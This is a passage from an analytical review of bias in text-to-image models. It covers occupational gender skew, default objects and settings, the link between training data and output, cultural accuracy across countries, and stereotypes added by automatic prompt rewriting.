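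The average score was 2.39. Only the United States (3.35) and India (3.24) scored above 3. Canada was next at 2.82, and Greece (1.94), Japan (1.95) and Finland (2.03) scored lowest. DALL-E 2's pictures scored highest in India, and Stable Diffusion's scored highest in the United States.

A default can therefore fit a rich country poorly too. The scores had almost no correlation with GDP per person (−0.03) but a fairly strong one with population (0.64). The population correlation may depend heavily on India and the United States, the two most populous countries in the survey. The survey didn't test total GDP, the best predictor of how often captions mention a country. It also included only one African country, South Africa, so it provides little evidence about the places that captions mention least.

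People in different countries may use a five-point scale differently, and some of the ten things identify a country much more clearly than others. A picture of an American flag is wrong for Finland, while a picture of a beach could suit many countries. Participants within a country agreed most about flags and least about kitchens.

### People

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later audits. As Gupta and Brown recount in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Bianchi and colleagues found that the images DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion produced for occupational prompts reflected historical stereotypes instead of today's workforce, and Luccioni and colleagues found mostly white and male images across 150 occupations. Luccioni and colleagues' ranking of occupations by bias correlated at 0.68 with gender majorities in US job statistics, according to Cohen and colleagues; the models had evidently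 learned which jobs are more male than others.

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models had improved. They generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion, used face-analysis software to label apparent gender, and compared the results with US labour statistics.

| Model | Images showing men | Shortfall of women, all 20 occupations | Shortfall of women, ten historically female occupations |
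|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 41.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 39.8 points |
| SDXL (2023) | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 45.9 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 26.0 points |

Women hold 92 percent of hairstyling jobs in the United States, but only 31 percent of the hair stylists SDXL drew were women. Exaggerating the real majority can't explain this gap. The pattern looks more like a general tendency to draw men, on top of any stereotype about the job.

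Gupta and Brown's results for historically female jobs need some caution because other audits found different patterns. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that hairdressers and librarians came out heavily female in recent generators, although it used only ten images per occupation and model. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) reports mostly female teachers from SDXL Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, whereas around four fifths of Gupta and Brown's SDXL teachers were men. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, as may Gupta and Brown's gender-labeling software, which they set to assign a gender even when it couldn't detect a face. One of them checked 50 images by hand and agreed with 48 of the labels, but that sample is too small to rule out larger errors for particular jobs. They also generated every image at 512 by 512 pixels, although SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 work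 best at 1,024 by 1,024.

The audits' results are much more consistent for male-dominated jobs. Programmers, engineers, construction workers and firefighters were at least 94 percent male in all four models Gupta and Brown tested. *Exposing Blindspots* likewise found mostly male chief executives, developers and police officers.

Outsiders can test commercial systems only as a whole. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with four prompts that specify almost nothing, such as "a person, photorealistic", generating 400 images per prompt from each system. More than 96 percent of the people looked white. Gemini's images showed more women than men, while GPT's showed more men. Both companies presumably train on large amounts of web data, so the opposite gender defaults suggest that developers' later choices also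 matter, though differences in the data could also explain them.

*HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a man in 73.9 percent of 134 images of 67 occupations. The share was 82.1 percent when the prompt named the job and 65.7 percent when it described the work. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* found that DALL-E 3, unusually, drew predominantly Asian people and, in several occupations, mostly women. DALL-E 3's automatic prompt rewriting may have added these details about ethnicity and gender.

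### Objects, settings and style

Audits of gender or race start with a skew that somebody already suspects, but *OpenBias* (2024) doesn't need one specified in advance. A language model proposes details that might be skewed based on a set of captions, a generator produces images from the captions, and a vision-language model answers questions about the images. This method found defaults such as yellow trains and Apple laptops. *GradBias* (2024), a follow-up by the same group (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues), also estimates which words in a prompt cause a skew.

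To show how common such defaults are, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, generated 720,000 images of 100 everyday concepts with 12 models. They asked about four questions per concept, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and scored the variety of the answers by normalised entropy:

$$\hat H = -\frac{\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v}{\log_2 k}$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of images with answer $v$, and $k$ is the number of possible answers. The score is 1 if all answers are equally common and 0 if every image has the same one. With two possible answers, a 70 to 30 split scores 0.88 and a 95 to 5 split scores 0.29.

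The models' average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Rassin and colleagues count an answer as a default when it appears in at least 80 percent of the images. Depending on the model, 39 to 56 percent of the questions had a default. In one case, 98 percent of the cookies were round. Half of the prompts put the concept somewhere odd, such as a cookie in a volcano crater, so many defaults persisted in unusual settings. The 2024 model FLUX.1-dev consistently drew "a princess at a children's party" as white, in a dress and a tiara.

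The newest models in the study produced the least varied images. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev both had a diversity score of 0.47, while the first Stable Diffusion models scored 0.64. Larger models generally scored lower, but the 12 models also differed in data and design. Part of the older models' variety probably came from following prompts less closely, since the models that most often failed to draw what the prompt requested also had the highest diversity scores.

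Stable Diffusion 3 was also the least male-skewed model in Gupta and Brown's audit. A developer can apparently reduce one skew while the images become more alike in other ways, so an audit of gender alone could miss the loss of variety.

Cohen and colleagues search for the prompts that produce the strongest defaults. Their method works like selective breeding:

1. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the generator draws 15 images for each.
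2. The language model also writes 15 variations of each prompt that fill in the open details differently, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor".
3. CLIP compares the images with the variations. A prompt counts as strongly biased if many variations have no matching image.
4. The five most biased prompts survive. The language model makes two altered versions of each and adds five new random prompts, and the process repeats.

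The search found that FLUX.1 Schnell always put a playing dog on grass and drew only male scientists, and that Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. For "a photo of a nurse", most of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images were black and white, and FLUX often added a mask. Missing settings were the most common type of gap in all four models tested. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could default to photographic realism where a drawing or painting would have fitted the prompt.

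The model could usually draw a missing variation when Cohen and colleagues used it as the prompt. These defaults therefore differ from failures on rare subjects such as the jebena, because the model has learned the alternatives but doesn't draw them unless the prompt specifies them. Because the method searches for the worst cases, it can't show how strong the defaults are for ordinary prompts.

Details other than jobs can also lead a model to default to one gender. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a language model to write prompts that mention no gender but skew Stable Diffusion 1.5's images towards one. The prompts that had this effect mentioned particular activities, places, objects and clothing.

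### How well the data predicts the defaults

For everyday objects, older Stable Diffusion models reproduced the frequencies of details in their training data quite closely. Rassin and colleagues collected LAION captions that name a concept but leave a detail open, such as "a cookie on a table", and compared the pictures attached to those captions with pictures that three Stable Diffusion models generated from the same captions. The frequencies of details in the real and generated pictures had correlations of 0.73 to 0.88, and the generated pictures were about as varied as the real ones. With new prompts, the correlations fell to between 0.61 and 0.72.

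The researchers connect this to reporting bias, the habit of leaving out what seems obvious. Captions mention colour mainly when it is unusual, so a caption that says only "banana" usually accompanies a picture of a yellow one.

Girrbach and colleagues tested gender much more broadly by labelling people throughout LAION-400M. A detection model drew 277 million boxes around people, and the researchers kept the 200 million that were large enough to judge. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample by apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity. The researchers trained classifiers mainly on cases where all three models agreed, then used them to label the full set.

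About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women. About 28 percent showed people labelled white, four times as many as the next largest group, people labelled Black, while more than half had no clear racial label. Compared with their share of the dataset, men appeared 57 percent more often with captions containing crime-related words, people labelled Black 51 percent more often, and people labelled Middle Eastern about three times as often. The racial labels are rough, but two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier.

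Girrbach and colleagues then compared the data with the models for more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word $c$, let $x_c$ be the share of women in training pictures whose captions contain the word, counting only pictures that show just women or just men. Let $y_c$ be the share of women when Stable Diffusion draws "a picture of a" sailor, based on up to 100 images. The researchers drew the best straight line through these points, $\hat y_c = a + b\,x_c$, and calculated

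$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average of $y_c$ over all words. $R^2$ was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, with bias measured by how closely each word matched pictures of women and of men, it was 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the pictures.

The paper summarises this by saying that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70 percent of gender bias. More exactly, it predicts 60 to 70 percent of the *variation in bias between words*. If the data contains more women for "dietitian" than for "sailor", the images probably do too. The figure doesn't mean that 60 to 70 percent of the skew comes from the data, and it doesn't rule out the model amplifying that skew. Suppose three jobs are 50, 60 and 70 percent male in the data and 50, 72.5 and 95 percent male in the images. The points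 lie on a straight line, so $R^2$ is 1, although the model has more than doubled every departure from equality. $R^2$ would also be 1 if the model raised the share of men by 20 percentage points for every word.

The fit leaves a little more than a third of the variation unexplained for Stable Diffusion. Fitting curves raised $R^2$ by only one to three points, so the straight line isn't the main problem. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, because 100 images give only a rough estimate of a share and the automatic labels contain errors. These Stable Diffusion models also learned from parts of LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M, and used a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on unreleased data. Indirect associations could matter too, because a word that seldom appears with women may often appear beside another word that does.

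Nobody changed the data and retrained a model, so the result remains a correlation. Girrbach and colleagues also tried to repeat the analysis for race, but too few of the words appeared often enough with non-white people for a clear result.

### When captions say more than prompts

A comparison between all pictures of engineers and the prompt "a photo of an engineer" has a hidden flaw, because many captions state the person's gender and the prompt doesn't. Suppose the data has 1,000 pictures of engineers, 700 of men and 300 of women:

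| Caption | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender | 320 | 280 | 53% |
| Doesn't state it | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| All captions | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The prompt resembles the captions in the second row, so a model that copied its data faithfully would draw men in 95 percent of its images. It would seem to have amplified the share of men from 70 percent to 95 percent, even though it had only matched those captions.

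Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that this happens in practice. In their samples from LAION, 68 percent of captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. They measured amplification for each of 62 occupations as

$$A = |G-50| - |T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. In the example above, $A$ is $45-20$, or 25 points. They then made the captions and prompts more alike, step by step, and recalculated the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

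| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 points |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification therefore disappears when the researchers keep the prompts the same but choose more comparable training pictures. The last row is a lower bound because many of those captions state a gender, and the model generated the gender stated. For captions that don't state one, amplification was 2.05 points.

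The remainder depends on the prompt's wording. With both restrictions, it was 1.11 points when the prompt asked for "a photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 points when it asked for "a portrait photo of" someone in the occupation. Attorneys were mostly male in portraits and mostly female when the prompt showed them "at work".

The method also leaves out some large errors, because Seshadri and colleagues excluded any occupation that was mostly one gender in the data and mostly the other in the images. It would exclude hair stylists, for example, if the data showed mostly women and the model drew mostly men, as SDXL did in Gupta and Brown's test.

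These findings help explain the variation that Girrbach and colleagues' line doesn't account for, because their counts include captions that state a gender. If most of the exaggeration comes from how people write captions, developers could try a different remedy and rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. Whatever the cause, a user who types "engineer" still gets a far smaller share of women than the data contains.

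### What the model should draw instead

Researchers who call a default biased compare it with some target, and they disagree about which one to use. Seshadri and colleagues give the example of a model that draws women in 10 percent of its images of engineers. Its error depends almost entirely on the target:

| Target | Women among engineers | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, all captions | 25% | 15 points |
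| Training pictures, captions that don't state a gender | 10% | 0 points |
| US workforce | 16% | 6 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points |

Comparing generated images with the training data is the right way to test whether a model adds its own skew. But the training data is a weak standard for what users should get, because it reflects who publishes captioned pictures. Among scenes with an identifiable location, a model that matched the data would place nearly half in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

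Real-world statistics seem more neutral, but someone has to choose which population to match. Gupta and Brown compared models used worldwide with the American workforce. Even in the American figures, "cleaner" could mean janitors, 29 percent of whom are women, or housekeepers, 89 percent of whom are women, and Gupta and Brown settled on 46 percent. Matching the workforce would also preserve whatever unfairness shaped it. For houses, a target based on the number of households would make India and China the most common settings, which might suit an encyclopaedia of world housing but not a user in Finland.

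The 2023 survey by Basu and colleagues uses each user's surroundings as the standard, so someone in Japan who asks for a house should get one that would look normal there. This probably comes closest to what many users expect of a kitchen or a road. However, the system has to know or guess where the user is, and a novelist in Japan who is writing about Brazil would get the wrong kind of house. The standard also works badly for images of people, because a user in a country with few female engineers would see few of them.

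*GRADE* and *OpenBias* give the best score to a model that draws every option equally often, as does the score that Gupta and Brown use to compare models. This target is easy to defend for gender in pictures of engineers, where the aim may be to avoid suggesting who belongs in the job. It makes little sense for bananas, which would have to be green or brown as often as yellow, or for countries, where Tuvalu would have to appear as often as India. The score also depends on which options are listed, since adding a rare cookie shape lowers a model's score even if the cookies it draws haven't changed.

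Cohen and colleagues only ask whether the images include most of the plausible versions that a language model can list, not whether those versions appear in fixed proportions. That seems a more sensible minimum for objects and settings, although the language model has its own defaults. This standard also doesn't help when users ask for a single picture, as many do, because one picture can show only one version.

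## What models get wrong when a prompt names a culture

Users can try to avoid a model's default by naming a country or a particular thing from it, but models often draw the wrong object, leave out distinctive details, use elements from a neighbouring culture, or repeat one dated scene.

Early tests dealt mostly with single objects. CUBE, by Kannen and colleagues (2024), covers cuisine, landmarks and art, according to *Evaluation of Cultural Competence of Vision-Language Models* (2025). Nayak and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists 1,000 prompts, eight countries and two models for CUBE. For CultDiff, by Bayramli and colleagues (2025), it lists 1,500 prompts, ten countries, three models and 4,500 human annotations. Both test whether the requested thing looks right and leave out customs that the prompt doesn't mention. Later studies are broader. In the most recent, *Toward Cultural Alignment*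 (2026), Ochieng, Ali and colleagues asked members of five African communities to judge illustrated stories.

| Study | What the prompts describe | Places | Image systems | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rege and colleagues (CuRe) | 300 named artifacts | 64 countries | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev] | Three per artifact and system |
| Nayak and colleagues (CulturalFrames) | 983 everyday scenes, such as greetings and festivals | 10 countries | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev], Imagen 3, GPT-Image | Three per picture |
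| *Exposing Blindspots* | 36 kinds of subject, from houses to doctors | 6 countries | Five open model families | 17 experts |
| Ochieng and colleagues | 199 four-picture stories about living with diabetes | 5 communities | FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] | 19 community members |

### The wrong object

The plainest errors are failures of accuracy, in which the model fails to connect a name to the thing it refers to, as when a bank and a man appeared in place of banku. Rege and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev] and Ideogram 2.0 couldn't draw the Ghanaian dumpling faithfully from its name and country alone, and that DALL-E 3 likewise couldn't draw a jebena. *Culture-TRIP* (2025), a paper on refining prompts, also concludes that adding a country's name doesn't help enough with things from underrepresented countries.

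The model probably treats the name as whatever familiar word it resembles. Pabellón criollo is a Venezuelan dish, but "pabellón" is also Spanish for a pavilion. One Venezuelan rater complained that the picture showed a kind of pavilion and had nothing in common with the dish. Another gave the same picture 5 out of 5 and suggested that the prompt should have said it was food.

Sometimes the image reflects only the country associated with the prompt. When asked for a Hardangerbunad, a traditional Norwegian costume, the model produced mountains and fjords. One rater gave the picture 1 out of 5 because it contained no clothing. Another gave it 5 because the landscape was part of Norway's heritage, while noting that it wasn't a bunad. The picture omits the costume and reduces Norway to its best-known scenery. The survey was also flawed because it asked how likely the item in the picture was to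 be found in the rater's country, so a fjord could score highly in Norway even when the prompt asked for something else.

The frequency of a name in the training captions predicts some of these errors. Rege and colleagues counted how often each artifact's name appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, then compared the counts with raters' judgments of whether the image showed that artifact. The rank correlation was 0.59 for food, 0.40 for celebrations and 0.34 for fashion, but only 0.10 for architecture and 0.04 for art. The researchers suspect the last two are low because so many of the buildings and artworks have tiny counts. The same counts had a correlation of 0.55 with ratings of food images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose training data isn't public.

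### A generic object of the right kind

When the prompt explains what banku is, the image shows a generic dumpling. This is still inaccurate, but the error is much harder for an outsider to see. DALL-E 3 made a similar mistake with an amphora by Hermonax, an ancient Greek vase painter. When the prompt described it as a type of Greek pottery, the system drew pottery but missed the details specific to Hermonax's work.

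Raters in the CuRe study describe several images that are nearly right. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew tallarín saltado, a Peruvian noodle dish, with the wrong ingredients. A picture of kue nastar, an Indonesian pastry, had an unrealistic star on top. Both raters quoted on the pastry mentioned the topping, but one gave the picture 1 out of 5 and the other gave it 5. Models don't always fail on rarely photographed subjects, however. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made an image of Hmong textile art from Vietnam that scored 5 out of 5.

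The equivalent problem for a whole scene, which Ochieng and colleagues call omission, is that nothing in it is wrong but nothing ties it to a particular place. An AmaXhosa participant from South Africa described one result as "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Many of the participants' examples concern the text of the stories, but the image model worked from that text, so it had little local detail to draw when a paragraph included none.

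Nayak and colleagues reported that raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything in the pictures alone that pointed to their country. Pictures for South African prompts tended to look generic or Westernised.

### Features from a neighbouring culture

A model may also get the region right but mix up the countries within it. *Exposing Blindspots* shows Chinese scenes in a Japanese style, clothing meant to be Korean that isn't, and safari scenes placed in Nigeria. These images are inaccurate, and they can also offend by treating neighbours as interchangeable.

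The study tried to measure the confusion with prompts such as "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic". Software grouped each model's pictures by their CLIP features, and the researchers compared how each country's pictures were distributed across the groups. A score of 1 would mean identical distributions. Averaged over five models, the score was 0.888 between China and Korea and 0.864 between Kenya and Nigeria. Pictures of the United States scored 0.892 against pictures from prompts that named no country.

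This measure can't separate a model's mistakes from real resemblance. Chinese and Korean buildings share features, and Kenya and Nigeria both have modern cities that CLIP could score as similar. CLIP may also miss the details that distinguish two costumes. The score supports the examples but doesn't measure how often the model is wrong.

Community members are better placed to notice when a model borrows from another culture. In the study by Ochieng and colleagues, Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa participants each objected to sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about their own communities. The language models that wrote the stories had added the sadza, so an image generator that drew it correctly would still have shown the wrong meal.

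### Outdated and impoverished settings

Stereotypes are a different kind of fault because a single picture, such as one of an old car in India, may be accurate. When Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.3, a 2022 model, for photos of cars in India, the cars it generated tended to be old and dilapidated, while real photographs from the dataset showed a much wider range. The researchers found this much less of a problem for American cars.

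The training data can't fully explain the dilapidated cars, since it contained the varied ones too. Something in training or sampling must have narrowed the range. Guidance, which favours the images most typical of a prompt, is a plausible cause, but the study didn't test it.

Other stereotypes involve wildlife and festivals. *Exposing Blindspots* lists wildlife among the clichés in pictures of Kenya. In the CuRe study, a Brazilian rater gave 1 out of 5 to a picture of São Paulo's carnival groups, and the comments called it stereotypically extravagant and wrong about how the people looked. CuRe's automatic similarity scores for the picture were high, so they did not reflect the faults that were obvious to the rater.

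Evidence that models generally make non-Western countries look old-fashioned is weaker than the examples suggest. *Exposing Blindspots* measured whether each picture was closer to a typical "traditional" or "modern" image. American pictures leaned modern in all five models. For the other five countries, the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and only Kenya in FLUX.1 [schnell] leaned clearly towards the traditional. The contrast therefore comes mainly from American pictures looking especially modern. The study covered only six countries, and its CLIP-based measure could have missed dated details, such as an old stove in an otherwise modern kitchen.

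### Every picture alike

Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.3's pictures of named countries looked fairly realistic but had near-zero recall, which indicated that they reproduced almost none of the real variety. This held across countries and continents. They compared the pictures only with training photographs that had short captions, because long captions would differ too much from the prompt.

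The gap is smaller on a second measure, the Vendi score, by which the real photographs were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. This ratio probably gives a better idea of the size of the gap, because recall heavily penalizes tight clusters. Part of the gap is simply a difference in framing, since the generated pictures were often close-ups, while photographs from the web show things in many surroundings.

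A model's pictures of one country can also resemble each other and differ from its pictures of every other country. Nayak and colleagues plotted the CLIP features of pictures by Google's Imagen 3 and found that those for Asian countries formed distinct clusters, while those for other regions overlapped. The plot doesn't show whether the model had learned real differences between Asian countries or used a few strong clichés for each.

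### Customs that the prompt doesn't mention

Some faults appear only in images of people interacting. CulturalFrames covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. GPT-4o turned statements from Cultural Atlas, an educational website, into short prompts, and people from each country checked the prompts. One statement says that some Indians touch an elder's feet as a sign of respect, and one of the resulting prompts was "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple".

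Raters gave pictures less than full marks for fit with the prompt 44 percent of the time. In 68 percent of these cases (about 30 percent of all ratings), they reported a problem with something the prompt stated. In 49 percent (about 22 percent of all ratings), they reported a problem with something it implied. Some cases had both. Partial matches counted as faults, so many of the pictures were partly right.

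The words that raters marked as badly drawn help explain why models failed more often on things the prompt spelled out. Prominent examples were "Iranian", "Brazilian", "Chinese" and "Japanese", along with broad terms such as "wedding", "meal" and "greeting". Raters often marked a nationality because something specific to the country was missing or because they couldn't relate to the scene. Marking "Iranian" counts as a fault in a stated word, but the missing detail may be a custom the prompt never mentioned, so the stated and unstated categories overlap more than the percentages indicate.

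About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned details stated in the prompt. Only about a third did in Japan and Iran, where most complaints were about missing rituals, clothing or local settings. Nayak and colleagues conclude that models miss unstated expectations more in Asia and the Middle East. The prompts and raters also differed between countries, so some of the contrast may come from what people chose to comment on.

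### What repeated editing does

Users can ask the system to correct a poor picture, but further edits often make it worse. *Exposing Blindspots* had a model edit generated pictures five times with the same instruction, such as to change the image to represent a modern house in Nigeria. Seventeen experts, each judging only their own country, saw the original beside the results of rounds one, three and five. They rated image quality and cultural representation out of 5, and the score was the average of the two.

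| Country | Change in score after five rounds, four editing models | Change, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | −63% to −70% | −10% |
| United States | −62% to −69% | −8% |
| China | −58% to −64% | −2% |
| Korea | −48% to −65% | +2% |
| India | −19% to −31% | +1% |
| Kenya | −6% to −46% | −1% |

CLIPScore, the usual automatic check, rose by 0.7 percent on average over the same edits, so a developer relying on it would have missed the decline.

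Scores for American pictures fell about as much as those for Nigerian ones. This points more to general damage from repeated editing than to a special weakness with underrepresented cultures, although the study describes the decline as an erosion of cultural fidelity. The combined score also doesn't separate image distortion from lost cultural detail. Stable Diffusion's stability may be less impressive than it looks, because it changed the pictures least according to a separate measure. The differences between countries are also uncertain, because each country had only two or three experts.

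A restyling test gives clearer evidence of cultural shortcuts, though it rests on examples from two models. When prompted to transform a scene into another country's style, the models kept the layout and often changed only colours or added symbols, leaving clothing and buildings as they were. When the target country was African or Asian, the people in the scene frequently kept their original appearance. Pictures restyled for the United States stayed photographic, while those for other countries often became drawings or paintings.

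### What people from the depicted groups object to

Rege and colleagues asked raters to score how stereotypical and how offensive each picture was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a lot). The table gives the average scores for artifacts from developed economies (North) and developing ones (South), as the United Nations classifies them.

| System | Stereotypical, North | Stereotypical, South | Offensive, North | Offensive, South |
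|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (2024) | 1.75 | 1.91 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

Most pictures caused little offence. Pictures of southern artifacts became less offensive and less stereotypical in the newer models, while those of northern artifacts became more stereotypical. These changes are small compared with the spread of the ratings. Before rating stereotypes, participants saw examples such as African cities shown as slums, which may have led them to look for similar faults.

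Asian artifacts had the highest average scores of any continent for both offence (1.55) and stereotyping (2.04). Rege and colleagues note that the regional pattern agrees with earlier work, including ViSAGe (Jha and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that covers one model's portrayals of people from 135 countries. In CulturalFrames, raters flagged 10 to 16 percent of pictures as stereotypical, depending on the model, and more often for Asian countries, especially Japan and Iran. They saw one picture per model for each prompt, so they could not have noticed a stereotype that shows only when a model repeats the same portrayal across pictures.

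The written comments describe objections that a score can't convey. A South African rater complained that the person in a picture of the Kaapse Klopse, a minstrel carnival in Cape Town, was the wrong race. Comments from Canada mentioned missing Indigenous people and too little ethnic variety. A participant from the Xichangana community in Mozambique explained that nobody would wear a hat to a hospital consultation, because it is disrespectful. An outsider checking an image for the right objects would have no reason to reject the hat.

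Objections like these have little effect on how people rate a picture overall. In CulturalFrames, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.68 with fit to the prompt and only −0.21 with the presence of a stereotype. A developer who trained a model to raise overall ratings would therefore have little incentive to remove stereotypes, even if every rater noticed them.

There is much less evidence about how these pictures affect viewers than about the pictures themselves. Nayak and colleagues warn that inaccurate images risk reinforcing stereotypes and excluding people, but they measured ratings of the images, not viewers' beliefs. Ochieng and colleagues say they didn't test whether better-fitting stories improve readers' understanding, trust or decisions. These studies show that people from the depicted groups find some pictures wrong or demeaning, but not whether seeing such pictures changes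 what anyone thinks of the group.

### Which errors have become rarer

Newer models follow prompts better, but their cultural accuracy has improved less than their general appeal. In the CuRe study, raters scored how likely the pictured item was to be found in their country, and the average rose from 2.72 out of 5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.99 for version 3.5 Large. In a public contest where users choose between two pictures, the newer model would be expected to beat the older one 93 percent of the time. A country's wealth explains little of the remaining inaccuracy. European artifacts averaged 2.77 and African ones 2.83, and only North American ones were clearly ahead, at 3.29. Ratings varied far more between individual countries, from 3.91 for India to 2.28 for Ethiopia and 1.74 for Tunisia, though some countries had very few artifacts.

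The commercial systems in CulturalFrames did better than the open ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, fit with the prompt averaged 0.85 for OpenAI's GPT-Image and 0.79 for Imagen 3, against 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.63 for FLUX.1 [dev]. GPT-Image's remaining faults were split about evenly between stated and implied details, while stated details made up the largest share for the two open models. Failing to draw what the prompt names has therefore probably become rarer in the best systems. The comparison leaves out the many scenes with children that Imagen 3 refused to draw, and it tests each commercial product as a whole, including any rewriting of the prompt.

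Stereotypes haven't declined in the same way. Raters in six of the ten countries judged images from the commercial systems more stereotypical than images from the open ones, even though the commercial systems followed the prompts better.

The African study, which used the 2025 generator FLUX.1 Kontext [pro], suggests that problems with clothing, food and settings persist in newer image models. Participants marked the parts of each story that influenced their judgement, and said that 26 percent of the marked image areas didn't fit their community, compared with 14 percent of the marked text passages. These percentages cover only what people chose to mark, so they aren't error rates for whole pictures. The generator also made every picture after the first by editing the previous one, which may have added faults.

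None of these studies tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Nano Banana 2.1. A system that looks up banku before drawing it could avoid drawing the bank and the man, but if its search results are mostly tourist photographs, it could still repeat the same few scenes of Ghana.

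## How automatic prompt rewriting adds stereotypes

Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "an opposition politician in Australia". The rewrite for DALL-E 3 placed the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala on a eucalyptus tree in the foreground. An image model that follows the rewritten prompt will draw the Opera House and the koala, even if it would have drawn neither from the original.

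### Why systems rewrite prompts

Short prompts give an image model little detail. ChatGPT therefore turned vague requests into detailed ones for DALL-E 3, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The rewriting also enforced company policy, for example by removing public figures' names and describing branded objects generically. Google Cloud's developer guide *Use prompt rewriter* warns that turning off Google's rewriter may reduce image quality.

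Rewriting can also make it harder for users to get the image they want. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's automatic prompt rewriting reduces DALL-E 3's performance, study finds* describes an online experiment that UC Berkeley researchers ran with 1,891 people. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but rewriting cut that advantage by nearly 58 percent.

Users see less of the rewriting than they once did. In October 2023, ChatGPT users could read the new prompts by clicking on the images, as the programmer Willison (2023) noted. Urman and colleagues report that developers can now see rewrites through programming interfaces (APIs), but people who use the websites can't. The details vary by company:

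- Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that its DALL-E 3 service returned the rewritten text to developers but didn't let them turn rewriting off.
- Google lets developers turn off Imagen 4's rewriter, according to Google Cloud, but returns the new text only if the original has fewer than 30 words.
- xAI stopped returning its rewrites around March 2026, before Urman and colleagues could study them.

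### How far each rewrite moves from the default

Urman and colleagues built the WORLDVIEW prompt set to measure what automatic rewriting adds to prompts. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday situations, such as "a living room", on 14 topics from housing to policing. They then translated every prompt for 31 pairs of language and place and added the place, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian. With the originals, this makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

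They submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, then compared the rewrites in English, translating where necessary. DALL-E 3 refused many political prompts (72 percent for mainland China but under 17 percent for English-speaking places), so its results for some countries are incomplete.

The Contextual Markedness Score measures how much a rewrite changes when the prompt names a place:

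$$\text{CMS}(p,m,c)=1-\cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\,e(p,m,c)\big)$$

Here $e(p,m,c)$ is a vector that represents the meaning of system $m$'s rewrite of prompt $p$ for place $c$, and $\varnothing$ stands for the English prompt that names no place. A score of 0 means the two rewrites have the same vector.

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish-language prompts about Finland scored highest, up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places scored nearly as high. A prompt for a "living room" with no location given therefore gets a rewrite most like the one for an American living room.

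A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The comparison also mixes place with language, because the default prompts are in English and most of the others aren't. But language can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany came third, ahead of Australia and the English prompts for India. The length of the rewrites explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation.

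### Whether the same few words appear everywhere

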